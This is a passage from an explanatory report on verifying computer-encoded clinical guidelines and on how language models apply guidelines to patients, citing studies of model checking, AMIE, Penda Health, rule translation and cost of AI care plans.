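| The plan is right for this patient | She really is allergic, and the other drug will help her | Clinical evidence and judgement |

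Formal verification checks mathematically whether every possible run of a plan satisfies a stated property. It can establish the claim about safety, but only for the encoded plan.

People have to judge whether the code matches the guideline, because ordinary text has no exact meaning for a program to compare. A compiler's checks are not enough. *PathWISE* (2026) turned flowcharts for five NHS cancer pathways into code that passed these checks, but it could not resolve ambiguous criteria. The code may also be meant to differ from the guideline. *Adaptation of Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Groot, Hommersom and Lucas) describes a project that moved a heart failure guideline from hospital wards to outpatient care and left out about a third of the recommendations. Anyone comparing that code with the text would have to work out which omissions were deliberate.

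A proof cannot show that a plan is right for the patient. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) describes a system that formally matches recommendations to a patient's case. Some matched recommendations can still be inappropriate in context, so the system adds a review from the viewpoint of several medical specialties.

### How model checking works

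Model checking is a largely automatic form of formal verification in which a program explores every state that a model of the plan can reach. A state consists of the current step and the relevant facts about the patient at one moment. A transition is a permitted move from one state to another.

Consider an invented plan for a chest infection:

1. Record whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.
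2. If not, give amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.
3. If so, give doxycycline, which is not.
4. Review the patient after three days.
5. Finish.

The property to check is that no allergic patient ever receives a penicillin. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

□ ¬(allergic ∧ receives penicillin),

where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The checker looks for a run that breaks the property. Patients without the allergy follow steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and patients with it follow steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. That makes eight reachable states, because steps 1, 4 and 5 each occur with and without the allergy. Only step 2 involves a penicillin, and no allergic patient reaches it, so the plan passes.

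Now suppose that a programmer adds a response to an exception: if the patient is worse at the review, give co-amoxiclav, a stronger combination that contains amoxicillin. The checker finds this run:

allergy recorded → doxycycline → worse at review → co-amoxiclav.

A run that breaks the property is called a counterexample. The original allergy check still works, but the new response bypasses it, so the earlier proof does not apply to the adapted plan. The checker has to run again after every such change. Its input must also include the fact that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, or the faulty plan will pass.

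The programmer can repair the plan by limiting the new response to patients without the allergy. The property then holds, but the plan has no next step for an allergic patient who gets worse. The checker will report this gap only if someone has also set it to check that every patient who gets worse receives a new treatment or sees a doctor.

### What verification found in real guidelines

*Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes Protocure, a European research project that its members called the first attempt to verify medical guidelines with mathematical rigour. The team chose two respected guidelines, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in healthy newborns and one from Dutch general practitioners on type 2 diabetes. They found 61 problems while encoding the guidelines in Asbru.

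| Kind of problem | Jaundice | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | 1 | 4 |
| Missing information | 10 | 38 |
| Contradiction | 6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **44** |

For example, the jaundice guideline refers to a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, without defining "rapid". It also excludes babies who develop jaundice in their first 24 hours, because they do not count as healthy, but elsewhere it includes an instruction to test them. A doctor would do the test anyway, but a program that first checked whether the guideline applied might never recommend it.

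These problems emerged before anyone attempted a proof, so much of the benefit came from having to write the guideline precisely. Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the problems and thought most of those in the jaundice guideline were clinically minor, although one expert said some showed a lack of care in the design. They rated about half of the diabetes problems as not very serious and the rest as very serious or, in one case, extremely serious.

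The team then used KIV, a program for constructing proofs, to check the jaundice plan against its own goals. Intensive phototherapy, a treatment with light, should lower bilirubin by at least 1 milligram per decilitre within four to six hours. In more than a thousand automatic steps, KIV proved that the plan meets this goal. The proof relies on the plan's rule to stop the treatment if bilirubin does not fall. It therefore shows that bilirubin has fallen whenever the treatment is still running after that time, but not that phototherapy works.

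*Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking* (Bäumler, Balser and colleagues, 2006) reports the opposite result for the same goal. The model checker found a run in which bilirubin does not fall and the treatment does not stop. The results probably differ because the published stopping rules differ. Some babies start intensive phototherapy with bilirubin below the range for intensive treatment because ordinary phototherapy has failed. In the version that Bäumler's team checked, the test for lack of progress applies only while bilirubin is in that range, so these babies can stay on a treatment that is not working. The version printed with the KIV proof stops treatment whenever bilirubin is outside the range. It meets the goal, but if run as printed, it would start intensive phototherapy for these babies and stop it immediately. Each result holds for its own version, but a doctor would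 want neither version for these babies.

The model checking was fast enough to repeat after a change. The checker tested about 400 properties of some 30 plans in 3.5 hours on an ordinary computer of the time. Of these properties, 360 were structural, such as whether each plan can start and always ends, and 40 were medical. To keep the model small, Bäumler and colleagues replaced each timing condition with a random yes or no. This added runs that could never happen, so a person had to check whether each counterexample was a false alarm. The team reports "many" other forgotten cases but gives no count.

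Protocure also checked the jaundice plan against another organisation's quality standard, which allows at most one bilirubin test after phototherapy ends. The plan failed because it can call for two tests if observation lasts more than 24 hours. The team could prove that the plan met the standard only by assuming that observation lasts less than 24 hours and that bilirubin is normal when phototherapy ends and stays normal. Medical experts agreed that these assumptions fit most babies. The remaining babies are the exceptions, and they may need a second test. The check revealed a conflict between the plan and the standard, but doctors still had to decide which one to change.

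Model checking also found a defect in a stroke guideline. In *SPIN Model Checking for the Verification of Clinical Guidelines*, Terenziani, Giordano and colleagues (2007) connected GLARE to the model checker SPIN. Their model includes the guideline, the patient database, the outside world that supplies test results, and a physician who may choose any permitted option. They checked whether the guideline could start a "recovery treatment" after excluding it, and SPIN found a run in which it does. They mention "some inconsistencies" in the guideline but do not say how many.

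A counterexample can also help a hospital that lacks equipment. Terenziani and colleagues used SPIN to check whether every run requires angiography, an imaging test of the blood vessels, and found one that does not. A hospital without angiography could therefore use that part of the guideline, although it may suit only some patients.

The property to be checked can itself be written incorrectly. *A Hybrid Approach to the Verification of Computer Interpretable Guidelines* (Anselma, Bottrighi and colleagues, 2015) describes a check that patients never receive diuretics while they have hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver disease. If E means the patient has the condition and D means the patient receives a diuretic, three similar formulas have different meanings.

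| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E → □ ¬D | A patient who has the condition at the start never receives a diuretic |
| □ (E → ¬D) | No patient receives a diuretic while the condition is present |
| □ (E → □ ¬D) | Once the condition appears, the patient never receives a diuretic again, even after recovery |

SPIN evaluates the formula printed in the chapter's top row from the start of a run, so a plan could satisfy the property and still give diuretics to a patient who develops the condition during treatment. This may be only a misprint, but a checker given that formula could approve a dangerous plan.

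### Probabilities and cheaper proofs

Some recent work calculates how likely a good outcome is. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) models sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a set of states, with survival and death as the possible end states. Each transition between states has a probability, so the software can compute the exact chance that a treatment policy leads to survival.

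In a simplified example from the paper, one action leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to another state with probability 0.7. If half the patients in that state survive (an invented figure), the overall chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If only 30% of them actually survive, the correct figure is 0.51. The calculation is exact in both cases, so checking it would not show that the 50% estimate was wrong.

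The amount of work required has been another obstacle. Protocure's work on two guidelines took more than a person-year. Language models can now do part of this work. *PAT-Agent* (2025) uses them to write a formal model from an informal description, then tests the model with a model checker. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), which concerns agreement between networked computers, describes a design in which experts set the safety properties in advance and an AI agent writes both the formal model and the proof. If this approach carries over to medicine, clinicians and programmers could spend more time choosing properties and comparing the model with the guideline.

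### Test cases, simulated patients and monitors

A test runs the plan on one patient at a time. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe more than a million different patients, so tests usually cover only a small share of the possibilities. However, tests can use real records, which have gaps and oddities that a simplified model leaves out.

*Applying openEHR's Guideline Definition Language to the SITS international stroke treatment registry* reports a large test of this kind, which used the same rule language as Anani's team. The encoded stroke rules were run on the records of 18,400 patients from 232 hospitals and gave the same rates of non-compliance as conventional statistical software. This is good evidence that the code works as intended, but the test would not reveal a misreading of the guideline that both analyses shared.

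Written patient cases are easier to obtain than records, but the people who write them tend to choose familiar problems. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) used cases that reflect common courses of illness and did not test rare ones. It also warns that software must distinguish a condition that a clinician has ruled out from one whose status is unknown. In the chest infection plan, treating a blank allergy field as "no allergy" would lead to amoxicillin even for a patient with an unrecorded allergy, and a proof about recorded allergies would still hold.

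Doctors can use simulated patients to see how a plan runs step by step. Bottrighi, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *A Symbolic AI Approach to Medical Training*, built a version of GLARE that takes medical students through the melanoma guideline in this way. The same display could help an expert spot a strange recommendation. But the experts who write the cases enter data where the encoded guideline requires it, so the cases are unlikely to reveal that the guideline omits an important question.

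A run-time monitor keeps checking after treatment starts. Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, designed one for patients with high blood pressure. In their example, the patient takes pills at 7:00 and 21:00 and has five blood pressure readings a day. Each reading should be between 110 and 140, and blood pressure should respond one to three hours after each pill. A reading of 152 exceeds the limit and scores 140 − 152 = −12. A separate number shows how likely the violation is to be real. Missed readings also count as violations. If the cuff fails during a reading, the monitor reports a hardware fault rather than a medical problem. Depending on the event, the system can alert a clinician, lock the pill dispenser or abort a procedure.

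The design is a concept nobody has deployed yet. In its illustrative example, the dispenser records an extra pill at 21:02. The monitor can count the extra dose immediately, but it must wait until just after midnight to determine whether blood pressure responds. When an effect is delayed, a monitor can limit the harm but may be too late to prevent it.

Stopping a plan can also cause harm, as when the Turin patient's clot treatment was suspended because of heart failure. The jaundice guideline tells doctors to stop following it if they suspect a more serious disease, but not what to do next. A safer monitor would alert a named clinician and specify which treatments should continue in the meantime.

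### Properties that nobody wrote down

The main objection to formal verification is that a checker tests only the properties people give it. A model checker would have passed the Hodgkin's plan, for example, unless someone had stated that a child with a fever and very few neutrophils needs urgent intravenous antibiotics. People who forget an exception when writing the plan may well forget it again when writing the properties.

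The usual response is to check general requirements as well. *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines* (2008) distinguishes properties specific to one guideline from requirements that every good guideline should meet, such as not prescribing redundant drugs. Ten Teije's team cites a tool that searched a childhood immunisation guideline for combinations of conditions it gave no recommendation for, and found several missing rules.

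General rules can also limit what evidence a plan uses. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) developed such checks for genetics in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*. If a rule is meant to assess a single genetic variant but relies on a measure of the whole gene, the check rejects it before the software processes any data. A similar check for drug treatment could reject any dosing rule that accepts a kidney test from years ago.

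In the chest infection plan, nobody had listed "allergic patient gets worse" as an exception, but the general rule against penicillin still caught the error. A comparable rule for the Turin patient might require that anyone with a recent deep vein clot always has an active plan that includes an anticoagulant, unless a doctor has recorded a reason against it. Both the aspirin swap and the suspension for heart failure would break this rule, although it mentions neither ulcers nor heart failure.

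This reply is convincing only for exceptions that affect something in the model. If a patient cannot swallow tablets and the model cannot represent that fact, no rule about the model will detect the problem. Broad rules can also block good care. A rule against giving drugs that lower blood pressure to patients who faint would exclude the low dose a doctor might choose for such a patient who also has kidney disease. Designers therefore need to let doctors overrule general rules, and to keep these conflicts rare enough that doctors consider each one.

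## How language models apply guidelines to patients

Projects that encode guidelines by hand, such as CAREPATH, often spend three to six months analysing the guidelines and another three to six months building and testing the software, according to *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026). A language model, an AI system trained to predict and generate text, can read the same guidelines and a patient's record in seconds. It can also respond to a fact that no programmer listed in advance, which a trigger rule cannot do.

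Clinicians already ask language models for help with treatment decisions. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* study of 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians put to one AI platform between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Of the questions, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, compared with 13.9% for diagnosis.

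Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians that drug and device companies fund through advertising. Anupam Jena, a physician who is analysing 90 million questions asked on the service, estimates that in about 60% of searches a doctor describes a patient, including any other conditions the patient has, and asks what to do. These doctors want general evidence adapted to one person. Neither set of figures measures how often the answers were right.

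### One patient, three designs

Kabak and colleagues give the example of an 85-year-old woman with high blood pressure, cognitive impairment and a history of falls that injured her. Her doctor asks how to treat her blood pressure with drugs. The falls matter because these drugs can make a person dizzy on standing, so the usual treatment may be too strong for her. There are three main ways to use a language model here, and the information about her falls can be lost at a different point in each.

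| Design | How the falls can change the advice | How they can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises directly from the record | The record mentions them, and the model connects them with blood pressure drugs | Nobody recorded them, or the model overlooks them |
| The model advises from retrieved guideline passages | The search finds a passage about people who fall | A summary of the record omits them, or the search misses the passage |
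| The model translates guidelines into rules that a solver checks | A rule includes falls among its conditions | The model leaves the condition out of the rule, or the record has no code for it |

In the first two designs, the advice reads just as smoothly when it doesn't account for a fact about the patient, so the doctor has to remember the patient's falls to notice that the advice ignores them. The third design produces written rules, which a reviewer can check for missing conditions before anyone uses them on a patient.

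### Advice straight from the record

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used the first design in routine care. Most of its staff are clinical officers, non-physicians who may diagnose and prescribe on their own. A button in the record system sent the notes from a visit to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. The developers had not trained the model on Kenyan patients or given it Kenyan guidelines.

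In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 1,455 responses (99%) fully or mostly agreed with local guidelines. They also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), of which 37 raised major safety concerns and 78 raised minor ones.

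Only 14 responses did not receive the "fully or mostly" rating, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses did. A safety check that flagged only departures from guidelines would have caught at most 14 of the harmful responses.

Advice can agree with a guideline and still endanger the patient if the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. One response with a major gap in its reasoning did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Advice to treat her for appendicitis could follow the appendicitis guideline perfectly and miss a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal. Each response also contains many pieces of advice, so a reviewer may rate it as "mostly" aligned even if one recommended drug is unsuitable. Unsuitable drugs were the most common problem (54 cases), followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37).

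Some errors arose because patient records leave out facts about the setting. GPT-4o flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although slightly low readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also suggested tests that the clinics could not do and drugs that were not on local lists. In another case, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration.

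The model's freedom from fixed rules also helped some patients. One clinician had assessed a child for a cough and stomach pain. The model flagged the child's long-standing soiling and suggested constipation, which a rule written for coughs would not have done. The clinician then examined the child and started treatment. The clinicians' own notes raised safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 visits (37%), so the model may have made care safer overall. The review could not confirm this because it had no control group, but a randomised trial in Kenya tests the effect on patients.

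The 7.8% figure depends heavily on the reviewers' judgement. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. The team rechecked the major cases and found many of them debatable. In most of them, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, rather than proposing something harmful itself. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. If the model endorses a mistake in the notes, a clinician who changes nothing may count as having adopted harmful advice. The gap may therefore partly reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their plans rather than a preference for bad advice. A model that endorses what is in the notes is still a poor safeguard, because it is least likely to flag a problem when the clinician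 is wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also reports that a clinician's input can improve or worsen a model's recommendations.

### Advice from retrieved guideline passages

The second design gives the model the text of the guideline, so that it does not have to rely on what it absorbed in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In Kabak's system, it works as follows:

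1. The software cuts the guideline into short pieces and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A small language model turns the patient's record into a written summary.
3. The software adds the doctor's question to the summary, converts the result into numbers and looks for the closest pieces of the guideline.
4. A language model writes an answer from those pieces and the summary.

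A common measure of closeness, which Kabak and colleagues favour for health care, is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖),

where **q** represents the patient and question, and **p** a piece of the guideline. The score is high when the two are about similar subjects. It does not measure whether a piece would change the treatment.

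The 85-year-old woman's falls can influence the search only if the summary in step 2 mentions them. Even then, the search may return passages about ordinary blood pressure treatment instead of one about falls, because the question is mainly about blood pressure. Cutting up the guideline can also separate a recommendation from its exception. Neighbouring pieces share only about a twelfth of their text, so a warning two pages after the recommendation will be in a different piece, which the search may not find.

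Kabak's team tested the system on 70 questions about fictional patients, and it gave better answers than medical language models without retrieval. However, the guideline came from CAREPATH, where clinicians had already reconciled the advice for different diseases. The test therefore shows little about how the system would handle separate guidelines that conflict. The team also used only some of CAREPATH's chapters, omitting the one on frailty, so the search could not have found a warning that appeared only in that chapter.

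*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, a Google research system that reads whole guideline documents instead of splitting them into pieces. It has two linked programs, one that chats with the patient and another that plans treatment. The planner writes up to five search queries and compares them with the titles and summaries of 627 guideline documents, which together are too long for the model to read at once. It then reads the best matches in full, about six documents on average, drafts four plans and merges them into one with citations.

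Reading whole documents should preserve more exceptions if the search selects the right documents. Six documents may not be enough for a patient like Boyd's, who has five diseases. The collection combines guidance from NICE and from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for clinicians. If the planner picks one document from each source for every disease, six documents cover only three of the five diseases.

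Google compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada. Actors played the patients in 100 cases, each with three visits by text chat, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

| Plans that specialists rated favourably | AMIE, visits 1, 2 and 3 | Physicians, visits 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment agrees with guidelines | 89%, 91%, 93% | 75%, 76%, 81% |
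| Treatment is precise enough | 94%, 90%, 91% | 67%, 70%, 70% |

The published version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), reaches the same overall conclusion that AMIE's management reasoning was at least as good as the physicians' and that its plans followed guidelines more closely. But here too, agreement with guidelines differed slightly from good treatment. At the second visit, specialists judged that AMIE's treatments agreed with the guidelines in 91% of cases and were appropriate in 85%, compared with 76% and 71% for the physicians.

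The test was also better at measuring how well AMIE followed guidelines than how well it handled exceptions. Each case had a reference plan based on one guideline from each source. Many cases involved several diseases or a patient who withheld information, but the main results combine these with the simpler cases.

Referees' comments in the *Peer Review File* (2026) raise doubts about the comparison with physicians. One referee asked whether it was fair to judge doctors from India and Canada by British guidelines. Another read some of the transcripts and was troubled by how one physician handled a case, which suggests that the human standard may have been low. The same referee objected to errors in AMIE's intermediate reasoning, such as a suggestion to teach a patient with depression about symptoms of heart attack and stroke, though that suggestion did not reach the final plan.

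Earlier studies tested AMIE with actors, but newer ones involve patients. ReachMD's *Conversational AI (AMIE) in Urgent Care* (2026) describes a feasibility study with 100 adult patients and no control group. Google has also launched a nationwide study of AMIE in virtual care.

Citations help a doctor check an answer, but a model can cite the right guideline and still misinterpret it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found no invented citations but found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions that a guideline covers, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Its answers therefore seem least reliable for the patients who most need an adapted plan, though 11 small or narrow studies are limited evidence for such a widely used service.

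### Translating guidelines into rules

The third design restricts the language model to translation. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, tried it on 12 Chinese guidelines that cover SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs for diabetes that also protect the heart and kidneys. Heart, kidney and diabetes specialists had written their guidelines separately, so contradictions were likely. The system works in four steps:

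1. A filter keeps drug recommendations that name both a group of patients and an action.
2. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 matches the medical terms to standard codes.
3. The same model writes each recommendation as a rule with testable conditions, such as "kidney filtration below 45", and an action from a fixed list, such as "recommend", "avoid" or "contraindicate".
4. The software uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to test pairs of rules for a clash.

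An exception can disappear at the first step if the guideline words it as a general remark without naming a group of patients. It can also disappear when the text is translated into rules. An author trained in both medicine and data science checked 565 rules against the original text and counted a rule as correct only if every condition and action matched. By this standard, 80.1% were correct.

More than half of the errors (63 of 111) came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" might not repeat that it applies only to diabetic patients. When the model translated the sentence without its heading, the resulting rule applied to everyone. Another 23 errors involved drug names, such as confusing two drugs in the same class. In 14 cases, the model distorted a condition, for example by omitting an important exclusion or reversing a "less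 than" sign. These errors are dangerous because a rule with a reversed sign can recommend a drug to the patients who should avoid it.

After correcting the rules, Xie and Du used the solver to look for conflicts across the 12 guidelines.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Local: the two groups of patients partly overlap | Recommend the drug in diabetes with kidney disease; never give it to patients with symptoms of low blood pressure | 2,442 |
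| Implication: one group lies inside the other | Never give metformin if kidney filtration is below 30; avoid it below 45 | 115 |
| Intrinsic: the groups are the same | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in patients on dialysis | 37 |

The great majority of the conflicts are local, but the paper's figures for the exact share differ. The abstract gives 90.6%, while the counts in the table give 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594). Including the 73 pairs of redundant rules in the total gives 91.6%, which does not match the abstract either.

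The figures count pairs of rules rather than patients, so they don't show that most conflicts in clinics are of this kind. If 50 rules recommend a drug and 40 rules list reasons to withhold it, they can form up to 2,000 conflicting pairs. Many of these may be ordinary exceptions. A doctor understands that a warning against using a drug in people with low blood pressure overrides the general recommendation, but the solver gives the two rules equal priority unless someone has specified which comes first.

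Xie and Du therefore call for a ranking of medical priorities. Letting every strict prohibition override every recommendation would settle many cases, but not those that require a compromise, such as a low dose for the kidney patient who faints.

### How well the rules detect conflicts

Xie and Du then compared their system with language models working alone. They report precision, the share of flagged conflicts that are real, and recall, the share of real conflicts that the system flags. The F1 score combines the two:

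F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, without human correction | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max alone | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

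The test contained 97 conflicts. Judging by its scores, GPT-5 gave 24 warnings, 18 of them correct, and missed the other 79 conflicts. The full system found about 87 and raised about 18 false alarms. For patient safety, the difference in the number of conflicts found matters most, because a doctor can dismiss a false alarm but gets no warning about a missed conflict.

The comparison with DeepSeek is the most informative because the full system uses the same model for translation. DeepSeek alone found about 8 of the 97 conflicts, so the large improvement comes from the system's design, not a better model.

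Even so, the test favours the full system. Xie and Du built the test set from the system's own output, which clinical experts then corrected, so a conflict that the system had missed completely was unlikely to be included. The 90% recall also looks surprisingly high given the translation errors. If 80.1% of rules are correct and errors occur independently, both rules in a pair will be correct only about 64% of the time (0.801²). Some real conflicts can still be found with faulty rules, but recall might also be this high because the system had already found most of the test pairs.

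Local conflicts are also underrepresented in the test. They make up 94% of conflicts in the guidelines but only 20 of the 97 in the test, because Xie and Du kept all the rare kinds and sampled the common ones. Some of the nonlocal conflicts may not be real contradictions. For example, a doctor can follow both of the metformin rules listed as an implication conflict by avoiding the drug below 45 and never giving it below 30. If the test included pairs like this, a language model that judged them compatible would have lost marks for a sensible answer.

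Finally, the models are now old. AI companies have released much stronger ones since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its score of 0.298 is weak evidence of how well a current model would do. A separate solver also has advantages that do not depend on that score. It gives the same answer every time for the same rules, and a person can inspect those rules.

### Tests on patients with several diseases

Finding conflicts between rules is only part of treating a patient with several diseases. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three other models on writing treatment plans for four difficult cases. In some runs, the model worked alone as a general practitioner. In others, the general practitioner could consult a team of "specialists", played by the same model, who debated each conflict for up to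 five rounds.

The team did no better than the single practitioner. The best models gave correct advice that addressed every treatment goal but left out some necessary steps. Such advice is easy to mistake for a full plan because nothing in it looks wrong. Other models added unnecessary drugs, which created new conflicts.

One case closely resembles that of the Turin patient whose warfarin the software replaced with aspirin. A 67-year-old woman takes warfarin for an artificial heart valve and needs an antibiotic that strengthens the drug's effect. The preferred answer is to choose another antibiotic, or to lower the warfarin dose by 10–20% and check her blood after three to five days. Both options keep her on warfarin, and the second requires the model to specify the dose reduction and the timing of the blood test as well as the drug.

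The standard for a correct answer can change quickly. In another case, the prepared answer was to stop a patient's stomach-protecting drug because it worsened her osteoporosis. By the time of the study, guidelines recommended continuing the drug, so Wu and colleagues also accepted plans that kept it. A model that matched the old answer would have scored well while giving outdated advice.

Four cases are too few to show how often models fail. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test with 100 clinical cases, for which 29 physicians rated possible tests, drugs and other actions as helpful or harmful. Models made severe errors in up to 22% of cases. They scored between 46.1% and 69.5% for avoiding harm, and between 28.2% and 67.1% for recommending all the highly appropriate actions.

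*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026) provides a public collection for testing models on questions that clinicians really ask.

### Plans that add too much

Models can also recommend too much care. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study of 24 AI systems that wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. The researchers compared each plan with the treating physician's recorded plan and priced the tests and referrals at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans.

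TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the 20 general-purpose models' plans cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians'. Average costs ranged from $209 to $599 depending on the model. Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits, but the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits. They often chose a standard set, such as a blood count, a thyroid test and a cholesterol test. Systems built specifically for medicine were no more conservative in what they recommended.

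Routine tests can cause harm. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If a healthy person has 20 independent measurements, the chance that at least one falls outside the range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real blood tests are not fully independent, so the true figure is lower, but a broad panel will still produce many false alarms. Each may lead to another test or to a drug the patient does not need, and a patient with five diseases already has many tests and takes many drugs.

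The physicians' plans are not a perfect standard. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included something that guidelines support and the physician had left out. The physicians had also seen their patients, while the models had only the notes, and a doctor who can see that a patient looks well has a better reason to skip a test. Instructing the models to keep costs down narrowed the gap between their plans and the physicians' but did not close it, and the instruction did not specify which of the extra tests were useful.

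## What goes wrong when a plan is rigid or wrongly adapted

Unnecessary tests are a fairly mild harm, but decision support can also cause more serious ones. The remedy depends on whether the software blocked a justified departure from the plan, used incomplete or outdated data, applied a faulty rule, or adapted the plan wrongly.

| Cause | Documented case | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked departure | A near-total block on prescribing two drugs together | Four patients got a drug they needed late or not at all |
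| Missing data | A steroid prescription that did not appear in a second record system | One patient needed emergency care |
| Faulty rule | A reminder that looked for an old drug code | Thousands of missing reminders, with no count of harm |
| Wrong adaptation | A risky cancer drug recommended for a man with severe bleeding | None known, as the man was apparently a test case |

### A near-total block on two drugs

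Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which the ordering software at two hospitals blocked the combination for 985 clinicians from August 2006, while 986 others continued to get phone calls.

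Clinicians saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get round the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The team called it a "nearly hard stop" because it could be bypassed in these ways. A hard stop holds an order until the clinician takes a further step, whereas a soft alert only warns.

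The team counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts in the block group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar write that the block made reordering 88% less likely, but that figure matches the drop in the odds of reordering. The reorder rate fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%.

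Ten minutes is a short time for a pharmacist to notice an order and phone about it, so the trial may understate how often the calls worked. The measure also counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed.

Every month, the investigators looked for patients whose treatment the block had delayed or prevented, and they found four. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got warfarin one day and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure that the block would work and the control group would miss out.

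The alerts in the block group involved only 52 patients, so four is not a small number. The wording of the alerts may have contributed. Clinicians who ordered the antibiotic saw a message that urgent need was a valid exception and that the pharmacy could help. Clinicians who ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic. That message did not mention the usual compromise, a lower warfarin dose with an early blood test, which was an accepted answer for the woman with the artificial heart valve.

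It is unknown whether the block did more good than harm. Finding out would have required counting the bleeds in the records of patients who received both drugs, and Strom and Schinnar report no such count.

### Fixed fluid volumes in sepsis

The drug block was a local rule at two hospitals, but the disputed rule in sepsis comes from an international guideline. Sepsis can lower blood pressure dangerously, and doctors respond by giving fluid into a vein. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is 2.1 litres for a person weighing 70 kilograms. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as low. According to *Fluids in sepsis*, the figure is based on the average amount that patients in clinical trials had received before they were assigned a treatment.

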